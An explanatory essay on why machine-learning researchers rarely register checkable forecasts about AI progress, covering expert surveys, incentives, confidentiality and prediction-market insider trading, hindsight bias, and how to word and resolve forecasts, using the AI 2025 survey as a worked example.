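# Why AI researchers rarely register predictions, and what public forecast records show about AI progress

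## What is a registered prediction, and how rare are they among machine-learning researchers?

A registered prediction is a forecast that someone writes down and dates before anyone knows the outcome, in a form that other people can later judge right or wrong. In machine learning, the branch of computer science behind chatbots, translation systems and coding assistants, programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. People in the field constantly talk about what it will produce next, but a few years later it is usually hard to say whether they were right. Registering predictions is meant to avoid that problem.

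A registered prediction has five parts: a claim about the world, a date for judging it, a probability (or an interval, if the claim concerns a quantity), a resolution criterion, and a record from before the outcome that the forecaster cannot quietly rewrite. The resolution criterion states the rule and source that will settle the question, and forecasters say that a question "resolves" when someone applies the rule. Psychologists and medical researchers have a related practice called preregistration, in which they time-stamp their plan for a study before they collect the data. Unlike a registered prediction, preregistration requires a study but not a forecast.

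### The same belief, written twice

Suppose a researcher says on a conference panel in December 2026, "Models will be doing ordinary bookkeeping before long." Everyone would understand the remark, but nobody could ever score it as right or wrong. The same belief could be written as a registered prediction about scores on LedgerTest, a test invented for this example, with 500 bookkeeping tasks that have known answers.

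> I think there is a 65% chance that the top score on the public LedgerTest leaderboard will be 80% or higher on 31 December 2027. My 90% interval for that score is 66% to 95%. I will use the leaderboard as it stands at noon UTC that day, excluding any entry that the maintainers have flagged for training on the test tasks. If the site is down, I will use the last archived copy. I am posting this on 4 December 2026, when the top score is 41%.

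Suppose the top score on the day is 74%. After the panel remark, an enthusiast could sincerely say that automated bookkeeping has arrived, and a sceptic could just as sincerely say that it hasn't. The written prediction leaves much less to argue about. Its claim is false, but the forecaster gave it only a 65% probability, so it isn't a bad miss, and 74% lies inside the interval. Without the date, the forecaster could ask for more time, and without the probability, a confident error would look the same as a hesitant one. If a flagged entry had scored 82%, only the rule about flagged entries would have prevented a dispute.

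Real remarks tend to have some of these parts and lack others. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The claim has a date but no probability and no rule about which code counts. Jessica Taylor, who posts on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, grades a batch of AI predictions every year. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor marked Amodei's false "in the relevant sense" and refused to judge it by lines of code. A reader replied that lines of code were a fairly natural reading. The two then considered all the code in the world, the code that large technology companies merge into their products, and the code at Anthropic. All of these readings are reasonable, but people were choosing between them after the deadline had passed.

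### Some vocabulary

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Benchmarks are convenient for forecasters because someone else publishes the scores, but a high score may be weaker evidence that a system can do useful work than the benchmark's name implies.

A *credible interval* is a range that the forecaster believes contains the true value with a stated probability, such as 90%. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) describes 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 that he asked his readers to answer in this form. For example, he asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the number of mathematical theorems an AI system will prove. Carlini calls these ranges "confidence intervals", as many people do, but statisticians generally use that term for a different idea. The width of the interval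 matters, because a forecaster who answers "between 0% and 100%" to every question about a test score will never be wrong but will give no useful information.

*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. About 80% of the things that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely come true, and about 90% of their 90% intervals contain the answer. A single forecast cannot show whether someone is well calibrated. The LedgerTest forecaster who said 65% and missed may be perfectly calibrated, since 35% of such claims should fail. Carlini recommends stating a confidence because people who turn out to be wrong can then see whether they were confidently wrong or just guessing.

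A *superforecaster* is a person with a proven record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most of the superforecasters in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) finished in the top 2% for accuracy in at least one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The company Good Judgment added the others for their accuracy on its public forecasting site. Both contests dealt mainly with geopolitics, so the title is evidence of general forecasting skill but not of any special insight into machine learning.

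An *elicited forecast* is one that someone gives in response to a survey or tournament, rather than one they volunteer. Most of what we know about researchers' expectations comes from elicited forecasts.

### Cotra and Piper's search

The claim that researchers rarely volunteer checkable forecasts goes back to Ajeya Cotra, a grantmaker, and Kelsey Piper, a journalist, who wrote a blog called Planned Obsolescence. In 2023 they tried to find out whether the language models of the previous year or so, especially ChatGPT and GPT-4, had surprised experts, but they found few records of what experts had expected. "ML researchers rarely register predictions," they wrote in *Language models surprised us*. They made the claim in half a sentence, to explain why they relied on surveys of machine-learning researchers that AI Impacts, a research project, had run in 2016 and 2022.

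The supporting detail, earlier in the essay, concerns two of the field's best-known benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions across many school and professional subjects, and MATH has problems from high-school mathematics contests. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, organised a contest in 2021 to forecast scores on both and described his own expectations in a blog post. Cotra and Piper reported that they "haven't found any similar advance predictions" from other machine-learning researchers.

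Without other registered predictions, it is hard to tell whether Steinhardt was typical. The only evidence cited on this is his own impression that he had expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did, and there were no documents to check it against. For other researchers' expectations, the evidence cited is what people said afterwards. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers in the field, told a Senate committee that systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. There is no reason to doubt him, but his testimony doesn't show what number he would have written down in 2021.

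The evidence here is a search that found little. Cotra and Piper did not say where they had looked or for how long, and they did not take a list of researchers and check how many had made forecasts, so "rarely" is not based on a measured rate. The search still deserves some weight, because anyone who had predicted the jump of 2022 had good reason to say so afterwards, and Cotra's work brought her into contact with many academics in the field. It is very weak evidence about forecasts that never became public, such as planning documents inside companies or bets between colleagues, and about predictions on less famous subjects.

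Opinions about the future of AI are plentiful. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, cite a tally by AI Impacts of around 1,300 public predictions, as of 2018, of when human-level AI would arrive. The tally mixes individual statements with surveys, varies in quality, and covers only one event, which may be decades away. Cotra and Piper were missing a narrower kind of prediction, forecasts by researchers that others could have checked within a year or two.

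Nobody appears to have published a proper count since. Murphy and colleagues repeated the complaint in 2025, writing that public debates about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts", but they gave no figure either. The closest thing to a count is Taylor's yearly collection of predictions, which can't be used to calculate a rate. Taylor calls it a "convenience sample" and warns that people who make striking near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI soon. The collection also includes company heads, journalists and pseudonymous accounts as well as researchers.

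The collection is more useful for showing what public predictions are like. Most entries for 2025 include no probability. Andrew Critch, an exception, put 75% on artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2028. He defined AGI as a system that can replace people in most human jobs, weighted by power, for less than a person costs. Even that prediction would be somewhat hard to judge. Will Brown, a machine-learning researcher, announced that he was "registering a prediction" and then forecast "at least 5 serious players in the west releasing great open models" within a year. He gave a number and a date but didn't define "serious" or "great".

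Checkable predictions from sceptics of fast progress are just as hard to find. Under *2023 in AI predictions*, the first collection in the series, a commenter asked whether Andrew Ng or Yann LeCun, two eminent researchers, had ever named a date before which AGI would not arrive. A quick search had found nothing. Another reader offered only Ng's estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI over the next hundred years, which is numerical but can't be used to judge his foresight any time soon. As late as March 2026, *Tracking expert influential predictions about AI*, a post on LessWrong, proposed a website to gather each prominent person's forecasts from interviews, posts and podcasts, because the most influential people often make forecasts there and never enter them on a forecasting platform.

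### What surveys leave out

Surveys of researchers' expectations don't normally give individuals a forecasting record, because the published results show the spread of a group's beliefs, mostly without names. Researchers have answered many such surveys. Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 on the arrival of human-level AI, the earliest from 1972. Their own survey is a fair test of whether surveys can provide individual records, because they made more effort than most to follow individuals over time.

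In the autumn of 2019, a survey went to all 2,652 people who had published at the previous year's meetings of two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. It received 524 responses, of which 296 were usable for the forecasts. Of the 228 that were dropped, 214 had no answers to the forecasting questions. A technical error had removed questions from some copies of the survey, but some of the missing answers may also reflect reluctance to forecast even when asked.

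Each remaining person gave three numbers about human-level machine intelligence, which the survey defined as machines collectively doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Some gave the chance of this within 10, 20 and 50 years. Others gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Zhang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's numbers, then used the median shape and scale parameters to draw a single curve for the whole group. The group curve crosses 50% in 2060, which is the survey's headline result but not any identifiable person's prediction. A figure in the paper also shows 50 randomly chosen individual curves, but readers can't find out whose they are.

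Zhang and colleagues also wrote again to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey. Of these, 84 replied, and the team could match 49 to their earlier answers, given more than three years before. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before with forecasts of AI progress. Among the 49, the date for a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, but in so small a group the shift was not statistically significant. The team published only the group's shift, so readers can't tell which researchers changed their minds, by how much, or whether they were right to.

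Even if Zhang and colleagues had published respondents' names, readers could not have told whether any of them was well calibrated, because each person forecast only three of the nearer milestones, such as an AI system writing a bestselling novel. The answers also depended on how the question was framed. As in 2016, when people were asked for the year by which an event would reach a given probability, their answers implied earlier dates than when they were asked for the probability of the event by a given year. A survey forecast therefore partly reflects the questionnaire's design, whereas a researcher who volunteers a forecast chooses the wording and is accountable for it.

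Surveys are still useful for learning what the field as a whole believes, since a broad sample is better for that than a handful of volunteers, who are bound to be unusual people. But readers can't use them to decide which researchers to listen to. Later grading hasn't changed that, because Levermore (2023) scored the experts' median answers to the 2016 survey, and Scott Alexander's essay on the same survey, *Through a Glass Darkly* in Asterisk, also uses the medians.

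The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, comes closest to closing the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 and surveys the same people month after month, stating resolution criteria in advance and tying some of the pay to accuracy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) highlights this repetition as a way to track how individuals update. The panel did not return to a question from its first wave until its eighth, which the Institute reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026. *Introducing LEAP* lists finding out whose predictions prove most accurate as one of the project's aims, and Murphy and colleagues plan to let participants compare their own accuracy with that of others. The public, however, sees results by group, such as computer scientists or economists. Of the 719 computer scientists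 in the Institute's recruitment pool, only 61 had completed at least one survey by the first report.

Few keep public records of their predictions under their own names: Steinhardt, Carlini, the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, and the State of AI Report. The AI Futures Project's forecasters invited others to join them in a second year of the exercise in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The State of AI Report is an annual review that ends with predictions and grades the previous year's.

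## Why do researchers rarely put predictions on record?

Nobody appears to have asked a sample of machine-learning researchers why they don't publish forecasts. The explanations in circulation come mostly from forecasters. One of the fuller lists comes from Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*. Nuño Sempere belongs to a forecasting group called Samotsvety, and he gives seven reasons why forecasting AI is hard:

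- People who are good at short-range questions may be bad at long-range ones.
- Forecasts about AI seldom feed into a decision.
- The concepts are imprecise.
- Many questions resolve too late to be of use.
- Nobody collects enough of the historical data that forecasters need.
- The true hypothesis may not have occurred to anyone.
- Forecasters work fast and for little or no money.

Sempere had forecasters in mind, so his list only partly explains why researchers stay quiet. Reputation, confidentiality and memory may matter too.

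### Reward and embarrassment

A forecast that can be checked in two years helps everyone who wants to know whose judgement to trust, but it does very little for the researcher who makes it. It isn't a paper, and a hiring committee is unlikely to give it much weight, so an afternoon spent on it takes time away from work that would help the researcher's career.

The support for this explanation comes from hobbyist forecasters. Sempere reports that forecasting platforms generally don't pay, and that even the well-funded ones pay badly. He says hobbyists leave as their careers advance and they give up more income for each hour they spend forecasting, and that projects tend to end when the person running them moves on. He gives no figures, but he has first-hand knowledge of forecasting. If people who enjoy forecasting stop because of the lost income, a researcher with a conference deadline is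 even less likely to start.

Pay can't be the only reason, since machine-learning researchers usually review one another's papers for nothing, and many of them argue about AI on social media for hours. Their colleagues expect them to review papers but not to publish forecasts, and often nobody in particular is waiting for a forecast. Sempere complains that a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus opened with questions such as how many language-processing papers would appear on a preprint server by 2030. He would prefer questions more relevant to decisions, such as whether a particular line of safety research will succeed. A researcher might have a well-informed answer, but giving it would mean publishing odds on a colleague's project.

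A prediction that turns out to be wrong can also embarrass the person who made it. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, complains that people with confident opinions about AI choose claims that nobody can refute. Skeptics will say that AIs can never reason, but not that an AI will never beat a human at Go. Enthusiasts promise systems as smart as people with PhDs, but don't mention Berkeley's PhD qualifying exam, which a system could visibly fail.

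The best evidence that experts can do well as commentators without being accurate comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he spent roughly two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and had them give probabilities for outcomes he could check. On average they did little better than someone who assigned the same probability to every possible outcome, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended past trends. The experts the media consulted most were, if anything, less accurate than the obscure ones.

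In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner retell a story about how vague wording can hide disagreement. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year. One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant when they agreed on that phrase. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. There was no attack, but the phrase was so vague that an attack wouldn't have proved it wrong either.

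Tetlock's work gives less support to the idea that a clear miss damages a forecaster's reputation. When he went back to experts whose forecasts had failed, many said that the event had nearly happened, that it was only late, or that an outside shock had spoiled a sound analysis. He had promised them anonymity, so they had no public reputation to protect, though the promise suggests that Tetlock himself expected embarrassment to matter. An expert with such excuses can keep their reputation even when a precise forecast fails.

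In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. The prediction is a famous miss in machine learning, and critics have quoted it against him ever since. But he later won a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, so it can't have hurt his reputation much. A doctoral student, whose reputation is less established, might reasonably be more careful. That is conjecture, but it would be easy to test by asking doctoral students.

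### The work of wording, and the wait

Checkable questions about AI are hard to write because their terms are hard to define. Sempere mentions that Misha Yagudin, who gave early input on the essay, knew of at least five different working definitions of "human-level AGI". Even computing power per dollar is ambiguous. Chips perform different numbers of operations per second depending on the precision of the arithmetic, and people disagree about whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two. It can also be unclear how much a company has spent, for example if it raises a billion dollars from its chip supplier and its cloud provider, then pays the money back to them for chips and data centres.

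Sempere's own group needed to define a "leading lab". A list of names would go out of date as soon as a newcomer overtook the companies on it, so the group chose any lab that had, within the previous two years, carried out a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time. The rule is sensible, but applying it requires data on the largest training run, which Sempere points out might not be available in future.

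One remedy is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, did in its report *Future Indices*. Sempere likes the approach but notes that it costs more and that forecasters find it dull to answer the same question five ways. The next section describes other techniques for wording questions.

These examples are good evidence that wording a checkable prediction takes work, although nobody seems to have measured how long it takes. They explain why few researchers have made such predictions about human-level AI, but not the lack of predictions that Cotra and Piper found about MMLU and MATH. Those benchmarks had fixed questions and published scores, so a researcher could have forecast the next year's best result in one sentence.

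Slow feedback is another partial explanation. Weather forecasters can check their predictions the next day and learn from them, but someone predicting the AI of 2050 may never get that chance. Habits learned from short-range questions may also mislead people on long-range ones. Sempere's example is the maxim that things will change more slowly than you think, which tends to work over three months but may fail over thirty years.

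He also describes a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or some other great catastrophe. One forecaster correctly says 2% every year, and another says zero. In every quiet year, the forecaster who says zero gets a slightly better score. The chance of ten quiet years in a row is about 82% (0.98^10), so after a decade the worse forecaster will probably have the better record. It takes about 35 years before a catastrophe is more likely than not to have happened, which is too long for most researchers to learn from the mistake during their careers.

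Evidence on long-range accuracy is thin and somewhat mixed. Sempere quotes Tetlock's conclusion that the accuracy of expert predictions "declined toward chance five years out". He also cites a 2023 study in which experts forecast slow-moving variables in world politics 25 years ahead, and their probabilities had an average squared error of 0.07. Someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25, but if an event happens in about 8% of cases, someone who knows that and says 8% every time also gets about 0.07. A good score on slow-moving variables may therefore require little more than knowing that they move slowly, which would not help much in predicting AI.

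None of this should stop a researcher from making forecasts for next year. Carlini's questionnaire also provides feedback, since he offered to email respondents every January from 2026 to 2030 with their old answers and how accurate they look so far.

### What laboratory staff may not say

The people who know most about next year's AI systems work at the companies building them, and they have signed confidentiality agreements. Suppose that an employee of an AI company would have given the LedgerTest prediction from the previous section, a 65% chance of a top score of at least 80% by the end of 2027. Then the employee learns that an unreleased model has already scored 85% and is due out in the spring. An honest forecast would now be close to 100%, and anyone who knew where the employee worked could guess why. If the employee sticks to 65%, the record is false. The easiest course is to publish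 nothing. (A sealed forecast, dated now and opened later, would avoid part of the problem.)

Prediction markets sharpen the conflict because they pay for good forecasts. On sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works roughly as a probability. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, praising his site for creating a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market", but employers are less keen on that incentive.

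In early 2026, OpenAI fired an employee who, according to an internal message from the executive Fidji Simo, had used confidential company information in connection with prediction markets. A spokesperson told WIRED that staff may not use confidential information "for personal gain, including in prediction markets" (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*). OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. Gizmodo also reported that the data company Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts that bet on OpenAI events, such as the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In one cluster, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date of OpenAI's browser, all within 40 hours of the announcement. The pattern looks like inside knowledge, but it doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI placed the bets.

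Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026), published in March, found that few of the more than 100 companies, banks, law firms and other businesses its reporters contacted had explicit rules on such trading yet. AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) reports that Apple restricted its employees' use of inside information on prediction markets in a filing that became public in November.

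In May, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with fraud and money laundering. Prosecutors allege that he looked up confidential Google data, risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket in the last months of 2025 and made about $1.2 million (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). His lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges in early September, according to a WIRED story excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

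On 26 October a federal court in the same district refused to dismiss a similar case against a US soldier who allegedly bet on a military operation he knew about from classified information. Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) explains that the court read US commodities law as covering trades on misappropriated information. The court left for trial whether these contracts fall under that law.

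A researcher who posts a probability on a blog makes no money from it, so the trading rules don't directly apply. Ordinary confidentiality rules still apply, and companies enforce them even when nobody is betting. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, Sinkewicz (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly passed information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they violated its protocols for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). There is no sign that forecasts were involved, but a colleague thinking of publishing one would have noticed the firings.

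Confidentiality does constrain researchers, and the evidence for this is much better than the evidence about embarrassment, but it doesn't explain the general silence well. Cotra and Piper looked for forecasts made in 2021 and 2022, well before the enforcement of 2026, and found hardly any even from academics, who mostly had no secrets to keep. Company staff are also free to forecast many things they have no inside information about. A later section covers whether the companies themselves write down what they expect.

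### Fear of hype, and doubt about forecasting

Some people worry that a public forecast of fast progress will attract money and competitors, and so help bring about that progress. Sempere reproduces a February 2023 post that shows how this might happen. In it, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky has spent much of his life warning that AGI could kill everyone. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping the AI company DeepMind find funding, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

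Sempere suspects that Altman may have meant his post to hurt. Even taken at face value, the post is about years of writing and argument, and it is hard to imagine that a 70% forecast about a mathematics benchmark would lead anyone to start a company. Planned Obsolescence, in the essay that began this discussion, argued instead that badly underestimating near-term progress could be very risky, so it asked machine-learning researchers to register what they expected of language models over the next couple of years. If mainly the people who expect fast progress keep quiet, the public record will look too conservative, and governments may prepare too late.

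A warning can also hurt its author's forecasting record if people act on it. Suppose a researcher gives a 40% chance of a serious accident, and companies respond by adding safeguards that prevent it. The forecast will look alarmist. The researcher could instead forecast what would happen if nobody took precautions, but no one can check that forecast once somebody has taken them.

Other researchers may doubt that anyone can forecast AI, a doubt that Sempere takes seriously. In the standard Bayesian account of rational belief, a person assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses and updates them as evidence comes in. A perfect reasoner with unlimited memory would have the true hypothesis in the set. People often don't, and updating can't lead them to an idea they never considered. Sempere suspects that people have this problem with AI. He points out that observers in general failed to foresee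 the rise of large language models, and so did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's own organisation, which had been thinking about advanced AI for many years.

The difficulty of foreseeing progress is a good reason for modesty, which a researcher can express by registering a wide interval. Someone who thinks that LedgerTest scores are unforeseeable can publish a 90% interval of 42% to 100%. If other people publish much narrower intervals that contain the answer nine times out of ten, the doubter was wrong about what is possible. If the narrow intervals keep missing, the published record shows that the doubter was right.

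A few people have a better excuse. Sempere mentions a series of conversations in late 2021 between MIRI's researchers and people who disagreed with them about AI risk, which did not lead to a string of $100,000 bets. His explanation is that some views of the future make dramatic claims about how things will end but hardly any about the next few years, so their holders have nothing to bet on until it is too late to collect. He calls this "a disappointing position to be in", and he isn't sure that forecasting can do more than point it out.

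### Remembering what one expected

Researchers may not even notice that they lack a record, though all the explanations so far assume that they know this and choose not to make one. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been, given what they had read. Students who hadn't been told how the war ended gave a British victory a probability of 34% on average, while those who had been told that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff told another group that the Gurkhas had won, and those students gave a Gurkha victory 38%, compared with 21% among students who hadn't been told an ending. All the students had read the same account of the war, but those who were told an ending found it more predictable.

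Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth then tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students wrote down how likely certain events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. When the researchers later asked them to recall those numbers, the students tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth could detect the error only because they had kept the original sheets.

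Other psychologists have since found the effect many times. It may help explain why AI researchers rarely record predictions, though no study has tested this. If most researchers sincerely remember having seen ChatGPT coming, few of them will wish they had written a prediction down in 2021. Some prominent people besides Bengio have admitted that AI's progress surprised them. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had thought a humanlike mind was hundreds of years away, said that the progress had "completely caught me off guard".

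### Two attempts to change the incentives

If researchers don't register predictions mainly because they gain nothing by it, a reward should persuade some of them to do so. A series of machine-learning workshops on preregistration came close to testing this. Luca Bertinetto, João Henriques, Samuel Albanie and colleagues organised them alongside a leading computer-vision conference in 2019 and NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021. Researchers submitted a proposal that set out an idea, why it should work and the experiments that would test it, but no results. Reviewers judged the proposal alone. If they accepted it, the researchers could then run the experiments and publish a full paper in the workshop's proceedings, even if the idea had failed.

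Reviewers at the main conferences like to see a new method beat the best published score, so authors keep adjusting their method until it does and leave out the attempts that didn't work. The workshops' organisers wanted to weaken that temptation by offering publication for a good question instead. Researchers did take part, which is some evidence that they will commit themselves in advance when acceptance depends on it. But the workshops were tiny compared with a conference that accepted about 1,900 ordinary papers in 2020, the series appears to have ended in 2021, and the main conferences still review papers with the results already in them.

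A proposal also had to state a hypothesis, such as that a method would make image classifiers more robust, but not the probability that it was true. Reviewers could easily have asked for a line in each proposal such as "we think there is a 60% chance that the method beats the baseline by two points." This would have given the field a collection of small, dated forecasts by named researchers about their own work.

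Social scientists have had more success with an arrangement in which someone other than the forecaster does the tedious work. Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt made the case for it in *Predict Science to Improve Science* (2019), and the Social Science Prediction Platform opened the following year. A research team with a study under way posts a short survey that describes the experiment and asks people to predict the results. The team benefits because it can show what people actually expected if a reviewer says that everybody already knew the result. A finding of no effect is also easier to publish if most experts had predicted a large one.

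Some forecasters are colleagues to whom the research teams send the survey, and others are the platform's own users, some of whom return regularly. In *Forecasting Social Science: Evidence from 100 Projects* (2025), DellaVigna and Vivalt report that the platform's first 100 projects, posted between 2020 and 2024, attracted 53,298 forecasts. They had results for 66 of the projects. The total slightly overstates participation, since a person who answers ten questions in one survey supplies ten forecasts. The 100 projects are also a small share of the social science done in those years. Even so, machine-learning researchers have volunteered far fewer checkable forecasts.

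Like the surveys of AI researchers, the platform doesn't give individual scientists a public forecasting record. But it suggests that academics will make checkable predictions if someone else writes the question and answering takes only a few minutes. This approach should be easy to copy in machine learning. A team about to release a benchmark could ask a few hundred colleagues to predict the best score a year later, and publish their answers in the paper introducing the benchmark, naming those who agree to be named.

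### Is forecasting worth the trouble?

Better incentives would not remove all of Sempere's hurdles. Some questions, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, resolve only when the answer is no longer useful. Prizes don't help with such questions, even when the outcome is good, because a forecaster who correctly predicts unimaginable wealth for everyone will collect the prize when nobody needs it. Forecasters can instead be asked what another group of forecasters will think in a year, but then they are predicting opinions, and someone has to organise the other group.

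Forecasters also need past data to extrapolate from. Sempere would like regularly updated public data on many things, such as the price of computing, the size of models and AI companies' valuations. He contrasts a survey that one researcher runs every few years with a permanent system that would repeat the survey on schedule and use it to create new tournament questions five years ahead.

Sempere himself gives the best reply to the list by asking what people would use instead of forecasts. They can read books about superintelligence, commission reports from think tanks, argue on internet forums or defer to well-known intellectuals. He thinks that none of these works very well, and that forecasting "does OK" by comparison. He also thinks that switching to scenario planning because forecasting has flaws could make matters worse, since people who write scenarios may assume even more confidently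 that they know what form events will take, and may have no way of noticing when all their scenarios are wrong.

He concedes that forecasting will do worse than deferring to a brilliant theorist who understands where AI is going. But there are many theorists and they disagree, so an outsider who wants to find the brilliant one will need some evidence of who has been right before.

Sempere's least demanding proposal is to ask the same people short-range and long-range questions about AI and, once the short-range ones resolve, give more weight to the long-range answers of those who did well. He calls this a "Faustian bargain", because skill at short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones. In his experience, Samotsvety's forecasters were relatively inclined to expect AI to transform the world, while those the Forecasting Research Institute chose for its tournament on existential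 risk were more doubtful. Both groups were good at short-range forecasting, so a good short-range record was not enough to decide which to believe about AI.

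## How is a prediction written and stored so that it can be judged later?

People who write a forecast usually think its wording is clear until someone has to judge it. A survey about AI in 2025 shows how this happens, because its organisers published their questions, rules and, a year later, decisions. The website AI Digest and members of the AI Futures Project ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, with 421 participants. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) sets out the questions and reviews them after a few months, and the research organisation Epoch AI analysed the final results. Although the organisers were careful, most of their questions had some kind of problem.

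### What exactly will someone count?

A prediction that AI companies will soon make a lot of money needs a number that would show whether it came true. The organisers chose the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Annualised revenue is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is well above full-year revenue. Anyone who confused the two would have guessed too low. Epoch AI read forecasters' 33 explanations of their answers and found nine that clearly meant annualised revenue, two that clearly meant full-year revenue, and 22 that were too vague to classify. The confusion probably wasn't widespread, but a one-line worked example in the question would have prevented it.

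The form of the answer matters too. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, people asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median answer of 5%. When the Institute asked for the chance as "1 in X" and listed familiar rare events for comparison, the median was 1 in 15 million. Anyone registering a very small probability would do well to write it both ways and check that they believe both.

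Another question was about the best score "achieved" on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. By the end of 2025, nobody had published RE-Bench scores for some of the newest models. The organisers used a score for Google's Gemini 3 Pro that covered only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thought that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. In practice, people had been forecasting the best score that anyone would measure and publish. On Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, some forecasters predicted low scores partly because they expected companies not to publish high ones.

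### The date and the starting point

A prediction's deadline should include a time zone. When the AI Futures Project announced that its 2026 survey would close at the end of 25 January "anywhere on Earth", one reader asked whether that meant UTC+12 and another said it was UTC+14. The phrase conventionally means UTC−12, the last time zone to finish the day, so the readers' interpretations were up to 26 hours off. That gap matters little for a survey deadline, but it could change the outcome of a question that depends on a late-December release.

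Forecasters also need an up-to-date starting figure, because most of them reason forward from it. While the 2025 survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the highest known score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% to about 24%. Binksmith and colleagues report that the new score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. The organisers updated the reference figures. They knew when each person had answered, so they could report the earlier and later forecasts separately instead of mixing answers based on very different information.

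Other starting figures were already out of date. The organisers gave the best Cybench score as 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45%. Their revenue figure of $4.7 billion used an August 2024 number for OpenAI, and Epoch AI later put the companies' total at about $6.4 billion at the end of that year.

The same thing happened to the expert panel LEAP in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, but on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. A panelist who answered "3.4 hours" in April was predicting that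 the record would more than double, while one who gave the same answer on 10 May was predicting very little further progress. The LedgerTest forecaster in the first section avoided this problem by writing down the day's top score, 41%, next to the forecast.

### The test may change

The organisers specified that the Cybench question would use the 40 tasks in the benchmark's original paper from August 2024, even if its maintainers changed them later. This was wise, because a benchmark can change before a forecast is judged. OSWorld, for example, tests whether AI can carry out simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. Its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live data from the web. After publishing its analysis, Epoch AI also had to revise the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%.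 The median forecast had been 60%, so the revision doubled the forecast's error.

Who runs the test also matters. The survey's starting figure for o3 on FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own evaluation, but the organisers used Epoch AI's evaluations for the final result. Epoch AI's best score for o3 was only 18.7%. Forecasters who started from OpenAI's figure were therefore measuring progress from a score that the organisers would not have accepted.

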